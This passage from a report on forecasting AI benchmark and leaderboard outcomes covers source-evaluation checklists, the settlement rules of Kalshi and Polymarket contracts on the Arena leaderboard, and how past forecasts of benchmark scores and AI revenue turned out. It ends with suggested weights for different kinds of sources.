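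The date question is also too easy to pass. ATSU, an American university for the health professions, phrases it as "Can you find the date?" A table of Intelligence Index scores dated June 7 passes, though a revision made it obsolete nine days later, while a survey of how many businesses use AI would still be useful after that time.

The checklist can reward shared errors. Under accuracy, SA Health Library's *Grey literature* asks whether a source is "in line" with other work on the same topic. Five reports that copied the same wrong number would pass. Under significance, ATSU asks whether a document adds something unique, which favours the report that disagrees. Both questions are sensible, but unlike the formula for correlated sources, the checklist gives no way to trade one off against the other.

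AACODS is most useful for choosing the numbers that go into the error model. Doubts about a source's authority or objectivity are a reason to raise b, the allowance for bias. The source's date gives t. A source that adds nothing of its own should get a high r.

### Forecasting a leaderboard

A forecaster should first check whether a question is about AI or about a leaderboard. In 2024 the prediction market Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, listed a contract on the "difference in capability" between OpenAI's and Google's best models. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) shows that the contract paid out based only on the difference between the models' Arena scores.

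Forecasting who will top Arena requires completely different weights from forecasting capability. Voters' taste for long answers biases Arena as a measure of capability, but it helps determine the Arena ranking, so Arena's bias, b, is zero when forecasting the ranking. Other tests then matter only as clues to how voters will react.

Results on other benchmarks can be poor clues to a model's rank on a vote-based leaderboard. Scale AI tested GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on its own vote-based leaderboard, Showdown. Other benchmarks suggest that the model does better with more effort, but Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Insights GPT-5* reports that its Showdown rank fell as effort rose, with or without an adjustment for style. Even a forecaster who knew that the high-effort version reasoned best would have been wrong to predict that it would rank highest.

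The exact rules matter as well. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket both run monthly contracts on the top of Arena's text leaderboard, but DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists several differences in their December contracts:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What traders bet on | A named model | A company |
| Time of the check | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
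| First tiebreaker | Arena score | Arena score |
| Later tiebreakers | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of companies |

Both contracts start from Arena's rank with its style adjustment turned off. But Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that a Polymarket contract for December 2025 kept the adjustment on, so "top AI model" can have two meanings even on one exchange. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, later corrections don't count, so payouts follow a mistaken ranking even if Arena fixes it an hour after the check.

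In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three of Kalshi's contracts settled as "No" because Kalshi hadn't listed the winning model. This also happened in two other months of the 15 that DeFi Rate covers. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the leading company and still had no winning contract to buy on Kalshi.

The simplest forecast, that last month's winner will win again, has a good record. The winning company on Polymarket changed in only two of 14 month-to-month transitions, when Anthropic replaced Google in February 2026 and when Google returned in October. A forecaster who always picked the previous winner would have been right 86% of the time. Individual models are harder to predict. In DeFi Rate's records, the same model won two months in a row only seven times.

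Google's return surprised traders. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) reported on September 27 that Polymarket gave Google an 8% chance of leading at the end of October. That estimate may have been reasonable, because the winner had changed in only one of the previous 13 steps (7.7%), and events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen. Traders also gave Anthropic a 75% chance of leading at the end of the year. If the lead had a 7.7% chance of changing each month, Anthropic would have about a 79% chance of keeping it for three more months, so traders thought a change was only slightly more likely than the past record implied.

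Much of the uncertainty is about release dates. In August 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Kalshi traders gave Anthropic, whose model was two points ahead, a nearly 60% chance of having the top coding score on another leaderboard, LiveBench, at the end of the year. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight said the most likely thing to change the outcome was a GPT-5.6 model under OpenAI's Codex brand, which OpenAI had not yet released. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi hadn't listed. If one of those companies won, all nine Kalshi contracts would pay nothing.

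Market prices are still worth including, since traders lose money when they are wrong. Some traders may also know more than the public, because a company that tests a model privately on Arena learns its score before anyone else. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* reproduces Kalshi's rules, which bar people with such information from trading, but this ban is hard to enforce. Other traders are overconfident. Raab (2025) describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5 after noticing that others were misreading a ranking site.

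### How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict various threats to humanity and the progress of AI. Some were experts in the relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

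| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. The experts did better on all four questions, and multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to one. But all four results probably have the same cause, unexpectedly fast AI progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Over all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

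Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the extrapolation. Many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly, which suits extrapolation, so this result may not carry over fully to AI benchmarks.

A later survey had better results. It asked 421 people, mostly readers of the website AI Digest, for the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes:

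| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of ten points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30.

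Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that they had neglected the existing trend and had expected laboratories to hold back high hacking scores. Anyone forecasting scores has to predict which results laboratories will publish as well as how capable the models will be.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five on which the median was too high. The *AI 2027* scenario's forecast for it was also too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The faulty tasks that OpenAI later found may partly explain the shortfall, though they didn't set a firm limit, since newer models have scored over 90%.

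Forecasts of Arena scores have to allow for changes in the leaderboard too. *What is LMArena actually measuring* tests a published formula that predicts a model's score from its release date:

score = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the formula predicts a score of about 1,406. Two versions of the model scored 1,430 and 1,442, so the prediction was too low by two or three months' progress. For a model released in late October 2026, the formula predicts about 1,598, but Arena's leader had only 1,539 points in late November. The formula may have gone from too low to too high because progress slowed on the kinds of questions Arena's voters tend to ask, or because Arena changed how it calculates scores.

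Without past scores to extrapolate, people do much worse. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to each predict 20 benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. Their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, hardly better than guessing the mean every time, which was off by 21.7. Forecasters should therefore give a very wide range for a brand-new benchmark.

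Industry reports rarely publish their own forecasting record. The annual State of AI Report is an exception. By its own grading, the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the forecasts came without probabilities. It would be impressive if each forecast had seemed 20% likely, but poor if each had seemed 90% likely.

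### Weights for four kinds of question

The percentages below are starting points for a forecaster who has no variances to work with. They are judgements based on how each kind of source has performed and how old its results usually are.

| Source | Current ranking | Size of a gap | Long trend | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent leaderboards and indices | 70% | 45% | 65% | 0% |
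| Government tests | 10% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Developers' own scores | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Official statistics, payments and revenue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Consultancy and investor surveys | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

For a current ranking, a source's age matters more than anything else, so forecasters should give most of the weight to a recent leaderboard that tests the kind of work in question. Developers' own scores are useful in the first days after a release, when other results are often unavailable. If the leaders are within the margin of error, the best forecast is close to even odds. If a contract settles on one leaderboard, forecasters should give nearly all the weight to that leaderboard's current standings and allow for new releases before the deadline.

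The choice of tests can change the estimated size of a gap by several months, so combining suites with little overlap is better than picking the best one. Government tests get more weight here because CAISI uses some private tasks and publishes standard errors that include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Developers' scores get less weight because developers can choose flattering benchmarks.

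To forecast a long-term trend, forecasters should put the weight they assign to independent sources on those that measure old and new models on one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizons. Peer-reviewed studies should get more weight here than in forecasts of rankings, because the flaws they identify in a method stay relevant longer than individual scores do. A simple extrapolation is a good first forecast, and forecasters should have a specific reason to depart from it.

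Benchmark scores get no weight in forecasts of economic effects. The 421 forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Official statistics have the best samples, while payment and revenue data show changes sooner. Neither shows what would have happened without AI, so a well-designed study that compares similar workers with and without it deserves some weight even when it is a year old.
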